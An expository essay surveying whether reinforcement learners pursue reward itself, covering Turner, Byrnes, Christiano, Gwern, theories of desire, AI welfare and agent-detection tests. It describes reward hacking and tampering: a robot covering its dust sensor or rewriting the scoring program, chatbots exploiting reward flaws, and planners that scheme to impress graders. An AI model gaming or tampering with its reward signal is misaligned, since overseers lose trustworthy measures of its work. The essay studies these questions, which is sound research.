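Turner withdrew one argument. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward could become a system's main aim only if training reinforced thoughts about it early on, when the system would not yet know that reward existed. Similarly, people come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But language models have read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning starts. Like the second pizza eater, they can begin with thoughts about reward that a high score could strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, though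 he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it unprompted.

His test is whether an agent reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task without getting reward. To count against his prediction, a system would have to do this more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without having been told or shown how to maximise reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. This last condition is stricter than his own definition of optimising reward. A model that always wrote whatever it expected its grader to score highest, but never tried to influence the grader, would meet that definition but would not count against his prediction.

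The test's result can also depend on the task. In a footnote to the original essay, Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. If pleasure were the brain's reward, which he doubts, they would count as reward optimisers when choosing food. But many of them would refuse Nozick's machine.

One commenter on the restatement doubted that there is a natural line between gaming reward and optimising it, because a model that tampers with a function so that it returns a low value could be said to game the instruction "make this function return a low value". The reply was to lay out the causal chain and ask which point on it the agent is aiming at. For the dust robot, the chain runs from the floor to the light that reaches the sensor, then to the reading, the number in memory and the change in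 the robot's parameters. A robot that aims at the reading will cover the sensor, while one that aims at the number in memory might ignore the sensor and overwrite the number. Laying out the chain is clearer than choosing between two labels, and it shows that "reward" could refer to several of the links.

### The letter "e"

A dispute under Ringer's post came from this ambiguity. Suppose a reward function counts the letter "e" in a model's output, and training produces a model that deliberately writes as many as it can. Ringer would call the model a letter "e" maximiser, not a reward maximiser. A reader objected that there is no real difference between the two if the model's objective and the reward function are identical.

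The reader and Ringer meant different things by "reward function". The reader meant a mathematical function that assigns a number to every text and that many different programs could compute, while Ringer meant the specific code that produces the scores. A third option distinguishes these meanings, as it did for the dust robot. Suppose the model may write up to twenty characters and can also rewrite the counting program.

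| Option | Letters "e" in the output | Value of the original function | Number the program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write twenty "e"s | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Write nothing and make the program return 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The second and third columns always match because the original function counts the letter, so the reader is right that maximising the number of "e"s is the same as maximising that function. The last column can differ if the model can rewrite the program, but a model whose aim is to produce "e"s has no reason to do that. Ringer is therefore right that it does not pursue the signal. If the model cannot rewrite the program, all three columns match, just as the two dust robots behaved the same way when they could only clean or idle.

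The example is unusually simple because the function measures the model's goal exactly. A dust sensor or a human grader can be wrong even if no one has altered it.

### Planning agents

Errors in the reward matter most for agents that plan. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers an agent that learns a model of the world and a value function, which estimates how much reward a plan will bring. The agent can't check the real reward for plans it has only imagined, so it chooses between them using its own estimates. Byrnes compares this system to an agent with desires and a demon that edits them. If the agent's desire for something was 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon makes whatever the agent was thinking about less desirable. The agent and demon together maximise reward, but the agent plans for what it currently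 desires, which is generally not the reward signal.

Such an agent may still come to desire reward, either among other things, which Byrnes calls a weak wireheading drive, or exclusively, which he calls a strong one. This depends partly on the order in which the agent learns things. Learning assigns credit only when a prediction is wrong, so the first idea that predicts a reward correctly tends to keep the credit. A child learns that sweets are good and later learns that certain brain signals accompany them, but this discovery does not by itself make the signals desirable.

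We can put this in numbers for the dust robot. Let its estimate of the reward be

w₁ · F + w₂ · S

where F is 1 if the floor is clean, S is 1 if the sensor detects no dust, and both are otherwise 0. After each step, the algorithm adds a fraction of the error, r minus the estimate, to the weight of each feature that equals 1. Suppose the robot learned about floors first and has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. As long as clean floors always earn 1, the error is 0 and the sensor gets no credit.

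The weights change if the sensor makes mistakes. When the floor is clean but the sensor is smudged, the robot gets a reward of 0, so the error is −1 and w₁ falls. When the floor is dirty but the sensor misses the dust, the robot gets a reward of 1, so the error is positive and w₂ rises. If both kinds of mistake keep happening, the weights settle at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, the only pair that predicts every reward. A robot that plans with this estimate will cover its sensor once it understands how that affects its reward.

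Paul Christiano, who has worked on training language models from human feedback, made a more general version of this argument in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions that it expects to lead to reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training will tend to select the reward-seeking policy. Byrnes replied that an agent that already values the task may avoid experiences that would change its values, as people avoid addiction by never trying a drug. Christiano did not think this would keep the agent trying to complete the task unless reward and task completion agreed perfectly in practice. Byrnes answered that other features of the training algorithm, such as penalties that favour some policies over others, may outweigh a small advantage in reward.

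Christiano's argument is stronger when graders often make mistakes, as people rating long answers do, than when a program scores a simple game. By 2025, in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes had come to expect that advanced planning agents would explicitly want to impress the people grading a scientific paper, not just to write a good one. He grants that training's general tendency to produce high scorers doesn't prove this, since algorithms rarely find the best possible policy in a complex world. He also warns against taking reassurance from chatbots trained on human ratings. If that training goes too far, the chatbot exploits flaws in its reward by repeating the word "bean", whereas a strong planner would search intelligently for ways to exploit such flaws.

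Turner and the writer Gwern Branwen disagree about whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, optimises reward. AlphaZero uses a neural network to judge positions and searches through possible moves to improve on those judgements. Gwern argues that enough search reaches the end of the game, where the rules supply the true reward, so the network's errors no longer affect the choice of move. Programs of this type give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make the win more certain, which suggests that they are not pursuing a stand-in for reward such as captured pieces. Turner answers that the search relies on learned judgements, and that the system may be pursuing something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning.

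The distinction from the letter "e" example removes much of this disagreement. AlphaZero's search scores finished games with a function that returns one number for a win and another for a loss, and Gwern has good reason to say that it optimises that function. But optimising the function is the same as trying to win. AlphaZero's model of the world contains a board and no computer, so it cannot aim at the number as something a computer produces.

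### Policies that learn to learn

Gwern's other objection applies even to policy-gradient methods, the only ones Turner's essay covers. Suppose that only one of two levers pays out, and an algorithm trains a network with no inputs to choose between them. If the left lever pays, the network learns to pull left. If the payouts then swap, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its behaviour. Reward shaped this network but is clearly not its aim.

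A second network can be given a memory, fed the rewards from its previous pulls, and trained with the same algorithm while the payouts swap from time to time. If its parameters are then frozen, it fails perhaps five times in a row after the next swap and then abruptly changes levers, although no update has taken place. According to Gwern, the network has learned to estimate the chance that a swap has occurred. For example, suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the network starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the payouts have just swapped. Each failure is four times as likely if they have, so the odds rise to 256 to 999 after four failures and to 1,024 to 999 after five, which makes the other lever the better bet.

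This refutes the idea that a policy from such an algorithm can never see or pursue reward. Gwern points out that evolution is an equally blind process, and it produced people who can plan to win a game of Go. Cohen's agent that has to discover the aim of each new video game is another example.

A policy of this kind need not pursue reward. Gwern notes that a simple rule can replace the learned calculation and use a tiny fraction of the computation. A network that doesn't model the levers at all, but changes levers after five failures in a row, would behave much like one that estimates probabilities. Even a network that does estimate probabilities uses past rewards as evidence about which lever is good.

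### Reward as evidence of value

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx bases his account of reward on this evidential role. He distinguishes two things that people call a goal. A target state is a state of the world that an agent's actions aim to bring about, such as eating an ice cream. A success metric is a quantity the agent uses to represent how valuable states are. Terminal and instrumental goals, such as proving a theorem and first reading up on the subject, are both target states because a person sets out to achieve them. The success metric explains how the person came to have these aims.

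De Font-Reaulx agrees with Turner that agents do not usually learn to pursue reward as such, but thinks that reward does more than shape dispositions. An agent that keeps learning has to weigh acting on its present aims against exploring for something better, and it needs a common measure to do so. Neuroscientists have also found signals in animal brains that seem to represent the value of very different goods on a single scale. A policy that is frozen after training does not face this choice, so the argument applies more to people and animals than to most current AI systems.

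In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) then asks what serves as reward in humans. One answer is the innate signals that food, sex and injury set off. These are simple enough to drive learning, but if they are our reward, love and science are only means of producing them. Another answer is the satisfaction of acquired goals, such as our children's well-being. This fits what people care about but doesn't explain how they acquired those goals, since learning a goal already seems to require something to aim at.

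His own proposal is that the signal is evidence of a further quantity, basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. He compares it to sight. The signal from the retina updates our estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance and not about the retina. A standard learning rule does the updating:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value the agent expected in its situation, V(s′) is what it expects now, and δ is the correction to V(s). If a mouse with no expectations hears a sound and then finds cheese that gives a reward of 1, δ is 1, and the mouse comes to expect value when it hears the sound. Knowledge can also change an estimate directly, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories.

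On this view, a rational agent does not wirehead, because wireheading would create misleading evidence about the thing it wants. It can disregard a false reward once it knows the source, as we disregard an optical illusion. The idea is close to Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning.

The learning rule alone does not provide this protection. De Font-Reaulx notes that the rule produces correct estimates if the signal is correct on average, but fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as sweetness is about which foods are healthy. A covered sensor is also systematically misleading, so a robot that only applied the rule would come to rate covering the sensor highly. To avoid this, the robot would have to know that the cover caused the reading and have some idea of value apart from the reading.

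De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role, as the quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of how holy things are, even if nothing is holy. But this explanation requires Kurt to have such estimates, and the robot whose whole policy is the number 1.41 has none.

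## The view that caring is an inner state with a certain role

Kurt's estimates of holiness explain what he does because he has them and they guide his choices. Thoma, who rejects this view of preferences, says that most philosophical decision theorists hold it. They think that saying an agent cares about something describes an inner state that helps to cause its choices. A cleaning robot then cares about reward only if something inside it plays the role of caring about reward, and a theory of caring has to say what that role is.

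### The argument for mentalism

In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics", the view that economic theories are only about choices and that choices are the only evidence for them. Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about more than its evidence. For example, archaeologists have only pots, pans and other broken objects as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived.

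Their own argument for mentalism has three premises:

- Our best theories of decision-making contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs, and the theories could not be true without them.
- In any normal science, we should provisionally accept that the things our best theories are committed to are real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
- Economics is a normal science.

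Preferences and beliefs therefore have the same scientific standing as quarks. A critic might grant that they correspond to something real but deny that it is mental. Dietrich and List answer with functionalism, the view that a state is mental simply because it plays a certain role. The role of beliefs is to represent the world from the agent's point of view, and the role of preferences is to motivate its actions. Dietrich and List need only the weaker claim that playing such a role is good evidence that a state is mental.

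For any particular robot, the first premise is the doubtful one. If a robot's whole policy is the number 1.41, a one-line formula explains everything it does, and a preference for reward adds nothing to the explanation. But if a robot predicts the results of several plans and carries out the one it ranks highest, any adequate account of it must include the ranking. Large neural networks are harder to classify, because engineers can read every parameter without knowing what it contributes. Dietrich and List warn against assuming that a lower-level explanation always replaces a higher-level one, so a complete list of parameters does not show that a network has no preferences.

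Mentalists also think that when two explanations fit every recorded choice, there can still be a fact about which is right. The polite guest might have complicated preferences that depend on the company, or he might simply like large pieces and follow a rule of manners. The two explanations predict different answers if we ask him, and perhaps different choices in situations nobody has yet observed. Dietrich and List borrow a distinction from the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who calls a model paramorphic if it gets the behaviour right but not the processes behind it, and homeomorphic if it gets both right. As a paramorphic model, "the robot maximises reward" could describe all of a robot's behaviour correctly even if the robot never represents reward.

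### Dispositions with different causes

In *Preferences*, Guala accepts that preferences are real and help to explain behaviour, but denies that they are always mental. He holds that they are belief-dependent dispositions, and that we can know about them without knowing their mechanism, just as we can know that salt is soluble without knowing any chemistry.

Different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. In one of Guala's examples, Tony falls ill after eating pepperoni pizza and then refuses it on three occasions. The first time his stomach turns, the second time he remembers the illness and decides against it, and the third time he refuses out of habit. Guala thinks it is correct to say that Tony has the same preference all three times.

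The same pattern of choices can have a psychological cause in one agent and an institutional cause in another. A buyer who compares cars two at a time, and picks whichever wins on more of comfort, speed and price, can end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A hiring committee that votes on candidates two at a time can produce the same cycle even when each member's ranking is consistent. The buyer chooses this way to save mental effort, but the committee's cycle comes from its voting rules, and only changing those rules would reliably prevent it. Guala suggests using sociology to study committees, engineering to study robots and psychology to study humans.

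A functionalist can reply that committees and robots have minds too, if they have states that play the right roles. Guala objects that this would be useful only if a single science could explain the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots, which he thinks unlikely. The dispute is partly about the word "mental", but it is also about mechanisms, which matter for prediction. Suppose a robot reliably covers its dust sensor with a cloth that lies by the door. If someone moves the cloth to the kitchen, a robot that predicts the sensor's reading will fetch it from there, while one that acts from habit will drive to the door and find nothing. Guala accepts that knowing the mechanism usually helps us describe the disposition correctly. But to know whether the robot literally cares about the reading, we need to know the mechanism even if we can already describe the disposition correctly.

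### What representation theorems leave out

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives derive an agent's utilities from its preferences, and Leonard Savage's version derives its probabilities as well. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that these theorems show only how we can represent an agent, which would not establish that it has the states a realist wants. For example, we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, although it is not a human teller.

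They illustrate the gap with Sherlock Holmes. Holmes starts out as an expected utility maximiser, and then a blow to the head gives him all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns probabilities and utilities based only on preferences, so it assigns him the same ones as before the blow. A law of psychology might make such a case impossible, but the theorem contains no such law.

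One way to close the gap is to make the empirical claim that the numbers describe people's actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg think that the evidence is against this. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. The alternative is to define "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns. Every agent that has utilities then maximises them by definition, but we still have no reason to connect the numbers with desire.

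When the engineers assigned a utility of 0.3 to covering the sensor, they described its place in the robot's pattern of choices, which doesn't show that the robot contains a desire of that strength. If they had programmed the robot to calculate expected utilities, they might know that it contains one, but they would know this from the program rather than from the robot's choices.

### Zynda's second belief function

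Beliefs raise the same problem. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), shows that the preferences which let us represent an agent as having probabilities also let us represent it as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. His method is to replace each probability p with another number, b, and adjust the rule of choice to match:

b = 9p + 1

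value of an option = Σ (b × u − u)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and u is the utility of each. Since b × u − u equals 9 × p × u, every option's value is nine times its expected utility, and the ranking stays the same.

For the robot with two brushes, the calculation goes as follows, with a utility of 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one.

| Brush | p that it works | Expected utility | b that it works | Value by the second rule |
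|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Worse | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

The b-numbers run from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. They don't add up as probabilities do. For example, the better brush gets 9.1 for working and 1.9 for failing, which add up to 11 rather than 10. The robot takes the better brush whether its beliefs are described as probabilities or b-numbers, and we couldn't tell from any choice it makes which kind of belief it has.

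One response is that only the features common to all such descriptions are real. Zynda takes this to leave only an ordering of beliefs, so the robot can think one brush is more likely to work than the other, but not that it is much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that an ordering within each person's beliefs can't support some of the explanations we give. People quickly choose whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. They take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because those two degrees of belief are close together. We also explain why one person agreed to a claim and another didn't by saying that the first was more confident of it.

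### When two representations say the same thing

Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, agrees that Zynda's two descriptions can describe one state of mind, but denies that only the ordering is real. He compares beliefs to lengths. We normally represent lengths so that joining two rods corresponds to adding their numbers. We could instead represent a rod of m metres by 10 to the power m. Rods of 2 and 3 metres would then get 100 and 1,000, and the 5-metre rod made by joining them would get their product, 100,000. Nobody would conclude from this that lengths have only an order. Both scales represent the same facts, and anyone can convert between them.

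Roughly, Elliott counts two decision theories as the same theory in different formats if they meet two conditions:

- A fixed rule converts each number in one theory's belief function into the corresponding number in the other's, and a separate fixed rule does this for utilities.
- The converted beliefs and utilities always go with the same preferences as the originals, in whatever combination they occur.

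Zynda's example passes, because 9p + 1 converts every probability and the utilities stay the same. Other examples fail even though they yield the same preferences. Suppose dust will fall in either the kitchen or the hall, and a robot must decide in advance which room to visit.

| | Probability of dust | Utility of cleaning it up | Expected utility of going there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A, kitchen | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
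| Robot A, hall | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Robot B, kitchen | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Robot B, hall | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The robots make the same choice here and in every other gamble on where the dust falls. But no fixed rule turns A's utilities into B's, because a utility of 1 would have to become 0.625 in the kitchen and 2.5 in the hall. By Elliott's test, the robots therefore have different psychologies. Robot B expects dust in the kitchen and cares four times as much about the hall, while A has neither attitude.

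Attitudes to risk are a less clear case. One robot might have a degree of belief of 0.81 where a second has 0.9, but take the square root of 0.81 before multiplying by utility. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes the first robot, on the usual reading, as having a different psychology, with an attitude to risk that the second lacks. One can also read the 0.81 and the square root together as a more detailed account of how an agent comes to have a degree of belief of 0.9.

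Constructivists think that preferences come first and that probabilities and utilities merely summarise them, so they will say that nothing distinguishes Robots A and B. Elliott takes the realist view that an agent's beliefs exist independently of its preferences and help to cause them. A realist can use his test to tell which differences between descriptions matter, but the test presupposes that the agent has beliefs and desires. Elliott also argues, in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, that choices radically underdetermine beliefs and desires. A realist therefore needs a theory of desire that does not start from choices.

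### The reward theory of desire

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed such a theory in 2004 and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. On this theory, to desire P is to represent P in a way that makes one's learning system treat P as a reward. If a woman's thought that her daughter is happy contributes to the dopamine signal by which her brain learns, she desires her daughter's happiness. She doesn't thereby desire dopamine, which she may know nothing about. By the same reasoning, a robot would desire its own reward signal only if it could represent that signal and the representation triggered learning.

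Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, applies the theory to machines. Tan follows Schroeder in distinguishing three things that usually accompany a desire, namely a tendency to act, a tendency to feel pleasure, and a tendency to produce a learning signal. Only the last is supposed to be essential, and Tan supports this with cases in which one of the others is missing:

- The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that cannot move but hope for sunshine and dread storms. They seem to find sunshine rewarding, although they have no tendency to act.
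- In a 1991 experiment, hospitalised heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for as little as 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose that subjects in a separate study rated as worthless. They would not do it for saline.
- In a 2001 experiment, researchers played a tone to rats and then stimulated the brain areas that release dopamine. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised itself to process that tone better. When the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors there, no such change took place.

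The rats are good evidence that dopamine drives learning, but not that desire consists in driving it. The other two cases support the theory less than they seem to. We judge from the Weather Watchers' feelings about sunshine that they want it, and the story doesn't mention a learning signal, so it counts against the reward theory as much as against a theory based on action. The addicts worked for the morphine, and that is why we accept that they wanted it, as a theory based on action would lead us to expect. Tan also argues that the learning signal gives the deepest explanation of the other two tendencies, as chemistry does for the familiar properties of water. This is reasonable for people and rats, in which the signal and both tendencies normally occur together, but machines can have one without the others.

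### An actor-critic learner

Tan concludes that actor-critics, a common type of reinforcement learner, can plausibly have desires. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Both learn from the error in De Font-Reaulx's learning rule, r + V(s′) − V(s).

Suppose a light comes on whenever there is dust for the robot to clean, and the robot expected nothing before it came on. At first only the clean floor, which earns 1, produces an error, as the cheese did for the mouse. After enough practice, the critic expects 1 as soon as it detects the light. The errors are now

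- when the light comes on: 0 + 1 − 0 = 1
- when the floor is clean: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0

If a robot desired whatever produced a learning signal at the time, the experienced robot would desire the light and no longer desire a clean floor. A defender of the theory should say instead that a robot desires whatever supplies r. The clean floor still supplies r, as shown by the error of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 when the robot fails to clean.

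In the dust robot, r comes from the sensor, so on the reward theory the dispute about signal and floor is about what the sensor's state represents. Tan relies on teleosemantics, the view that what a state represents depends on its function. The engineers installed the sensor to detect dust on the floor, so its "no dust" state would mean that the floor is clean, and would be false when a cloth over the sensor hides dust. The robot then desires a clean floor, and the cloth fools it. If a state instead represents its nearest cause, the robot desires a certain pattern of light at the sensor, and the cloth satisfies that desire.

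For many language models, the grader represents the answer as correct and produces the reward, and the model only changes as a result. Either the desire belongs to the whole system of model, grader and training algorithm, or the model needs an internal state that does for it what our thoughts do for our dopamine system.

### The frozen policy

Engineers usually stop training a system before they release it. They fix the actor's parameters and may discard the critic. Taken strictly, the reward theory implies that a robot that desired clean floors during training desires nothing once training stops, although it drives around the same house with the same plans. A defender could reply that the robot retains a disposition to learn, but nothing in it would produce the signal once the learning algorithm is gone. The defender could also accept the result and say that only habits remain, which is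 believable of the robot with one parameter but much less so of a planner. Similarly, if an injury destroyed a woman's ability to learn from reward, but she still visited her daughter and worried about her, few people would say that she had stopped caring.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which search ahead through a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. A frozen planner still searches ahead, so his argument gives us grounds for treating it differently from the one-parameter robot, based on how each selects its actions. But Butlin's conclusion is about agency, and a system might act for reasons without having everything that Schroeder means by a desire.

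In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) identifies something else that may outlast the reward. She argues that the values of people and other animals lie not only in rewards and estimates of the value of actions, which reinforcement learners also have, but in how they divide up their possibilities. Masha, for example, grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer believes that she must keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" and never "spicy or not?", and this affects what she eats. Aronowitz would say that some of Masha's old values survive in her categories. A frozen robot might similarly go on sorting every situation into "dust" and "no dust" after engineers have removed the reward that made this distinction useful. The robot's categories also limit what it could care about,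 since a planner that represents only the sensor's reading cannot have the state of the floor as its goal.

### Desire and moral status

According to one leading theory of welfare, a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it desires. If the theory is right, whether anything can benefit a trained system depends on which of its states, if any, are desires. The table compares a planner that aims at clean floors, before and after freezing, with the frozen robot whose policy is a single number.

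| What counts as a desire | Planner, still learning | Planner, frozen | One-number robot, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to choose | Clean floors | Clean floors | At most, cleaning |
| A state that motivates choices | Clean floors | Clean floors | Nothing |
| A state that feeds a learning signal | Whatever its sensor represents | Nothing | Nothing |

If a motivating state is enough for desire, we could benefit the frozen planner by keeping its floor clean, even if we did the cleaning ourselves. If desire requires a learning signal, we could have benefited it only during training. Writing a higher number into the robot's memory would not help in either case, unless the robot wants the number itself.

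The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing systems may well have desires and therefore welfare. Their main examples are language agents, in which a program stores observations, plans and goals as text that a language model processes before acting. They argue that these stored states play the roles that several leading theories assign to beliefs and desires, and that a being can have welfare without being conscious. They claim only that there is a significant probability that some existing systems have welfare.

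One point in favour of their view is that experimenters can change the stored goal by itself. If they replace "clean the kitchen" with "clean the hall" and the agent drives to the hall, then the sentence was helping to cause its choices. A representation theorem could not show this about Holmes. But an experimenter could just as easily write "make sure that 2 + 2 = 4", copy the file a thousand times, and create a thousand agents with permanently satisfied goals. It is hard to believe that this would do anyone any good. A critic can say that real desires have many more connections. Meacham and Weisberg, following the philosopher David Christensen, note that our beliefs and desires are connected to emotions such as anger and fear as well as to choice.

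Guala's example of committees raises a similar doubt. A hiring committee may be disposed to choose Smith over Jones, and its records and voting rules may play the role of beliefs and preferences. If the university appoints Jones, some members may be worse off, but few people think the committee itself is. Dispositions and simple functional roles therefore seem too common to be enough for welfare, even if they are enough for preference.

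Many philosophers would add that committees and robots lack consciousness, and that nothing can be good or bad for something that feels nothing. Defenders of artificial welfare can point out that a desire can be satisfied without any feeling. On the desire theory, Alice's life goes better if her donation prevents malaria, even if she never finds out. But Alice is a conscious person who cares about strangers, so her case doesn't tell us whether a clean floor would make an unconscious robot better off.

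## The view that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour

An applicant may predict a hiring committee's decision quite well by treating the committee as wanting a good teacher, even though it has no brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on this kind of predictive success. On his view, a robot has reward as a goal if assuming so lets us predict its behaviour better, or with less effort, than describing its mechanism would, so we don't need to find a state inside the robot that plays the role of caring about reward.

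### The intentional stance

To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone playing chess against a computer could in principle work out its next move from its circuits, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win. Dennett thinks this assumption usually rules out about 90% of the legal moves.

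Dennett (1991) asks in *Real Patterns* when a pattern like this is real. He prints frames of 900 dots, with ten black dots alternating with ten white ones to make a row of black bars, and then adds random misprints. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the misprints takes far fewer if there are few misprints, since about ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900. With enough misprints, the second description is no shorter than the first, and the pattern is gone. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He counts beliefs and desires as real in this sense, and compares them to centres of gravity, abstract points that physicists nevertheless have good reason to take seriously.

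This differs from identifying preference with choice in three ways:

- Reliable choice is not enough. "Cleans 80% of the time" already describes the robot whose whole policy is the number 1.41, so ascribing a goal to it adds nothing.
- Exceptions do less damage. A single inconsistent choice breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, whereas for Dennett it is one more misprint to list.
- Beliefs come with the goals. Sam ate wasabi thinking that it was avocado cream, and ascribing both the mistake and the taste for avocado predicts his next meal correctly.

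Dennett finds the pattern in observable behaviour. He also disagrees here with philosophers such as Jerry Fodor, who think it must ultimately be a pattern of structures in the brain.

### The triviality objection

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that every behaviour maximises some utility function. Take any robot, and let

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

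The robot maximises U whatever it does, even if it only twitches. Zambrano (2005) proved a related result in economics. If an observer sees only an agent's actions and knows nothing about its payoffs or beliefs, any sequence of actions could have come from some utility maximiser. So if having a goal means maximising a utility function, everything has a goal.

Shah was arguing against the claim that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed because coherent agents maximise expected utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains "goal-directed" as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, which a twitching robot does not do. Shah is right that a representation theorem cannot establish goal-directedness by itself.

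The objection is much weaker against Dennett. We can write down the function U only if we already know what the robot would do in every situation, so U predicts nothing. *Real Patterns* deals with a similar trick, in which someone names the frames A to F and claims that "F" is a very short description. The names have to belong to a system that can describe any frame, and naming every possible frame of 900 dots takes 900 bits per name. Likewise, a function that lists a robot's answers to a thousand yes-or-no choices takes about a thousand bits. "It wants a clean floor" takes a few words, and also predicts choices the robot has yet to make. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* replies to Shah in a similar way, arguing that what matters is whether it is useful for an observer to model the system as a maximiser.

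### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. A device hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal and derives the behaviour from it. If the two start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the weighted average of the probabilities that the agent hypotheses give to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device hypotheses.

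A falling stone is best described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. Describing that network mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, while the goal of winning is very easy to state.

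Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a shape that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their model, a device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell ahead, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. Each agent heads for one balloon but may make some mistakes.

| What the shape did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
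| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to a balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because it is longer and harder to reproduce with a simple rule. Similarly, a cleaning robot that finds its way to dust through a rearranged house would count as an agent, while one that repeats "drive forward, brush, turn at the wall" would count as a device.

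The result depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. In another run, the shape headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description did better if an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent description did overwhelmingly better once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals. They accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability.

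### A causal test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) identify two problems with this approach. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for any goal to compress. The method also relies only on what a system actually does, so someone using it might mistake a lucky fit for a purpose. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe without being an agent that wants to stop the water.

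They propose instead that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. In their main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right, and moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

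0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the ice instead sends it the wrong way three times in four, the mouse has the 0.7 chance of getting the cheese by choosing left. A mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn about the new ice will switch to left.

The test can also separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. Experimenters cut the link between a variable and everything it affects, make sure the agent knows, and see whether the agent still adapts when the causes of that variable change. For the dust robot, they could fix the signal at 1 whatever the state of the floor, and then swap the good brush for the bad one. A robot that values the floor will find the brush that works, while one that values only the signal has no reason to. Similarly, the robot that wants a high score only because its owner scraps poor performers will stop adapting to changes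 in how it can earn one if the owner stops looking at scores.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under demanding assumptions, such experiments correctly identify a system's decisions and the variables it values. For example, agents must respond optimally to every change and must not switch between equally good policies without a reason.

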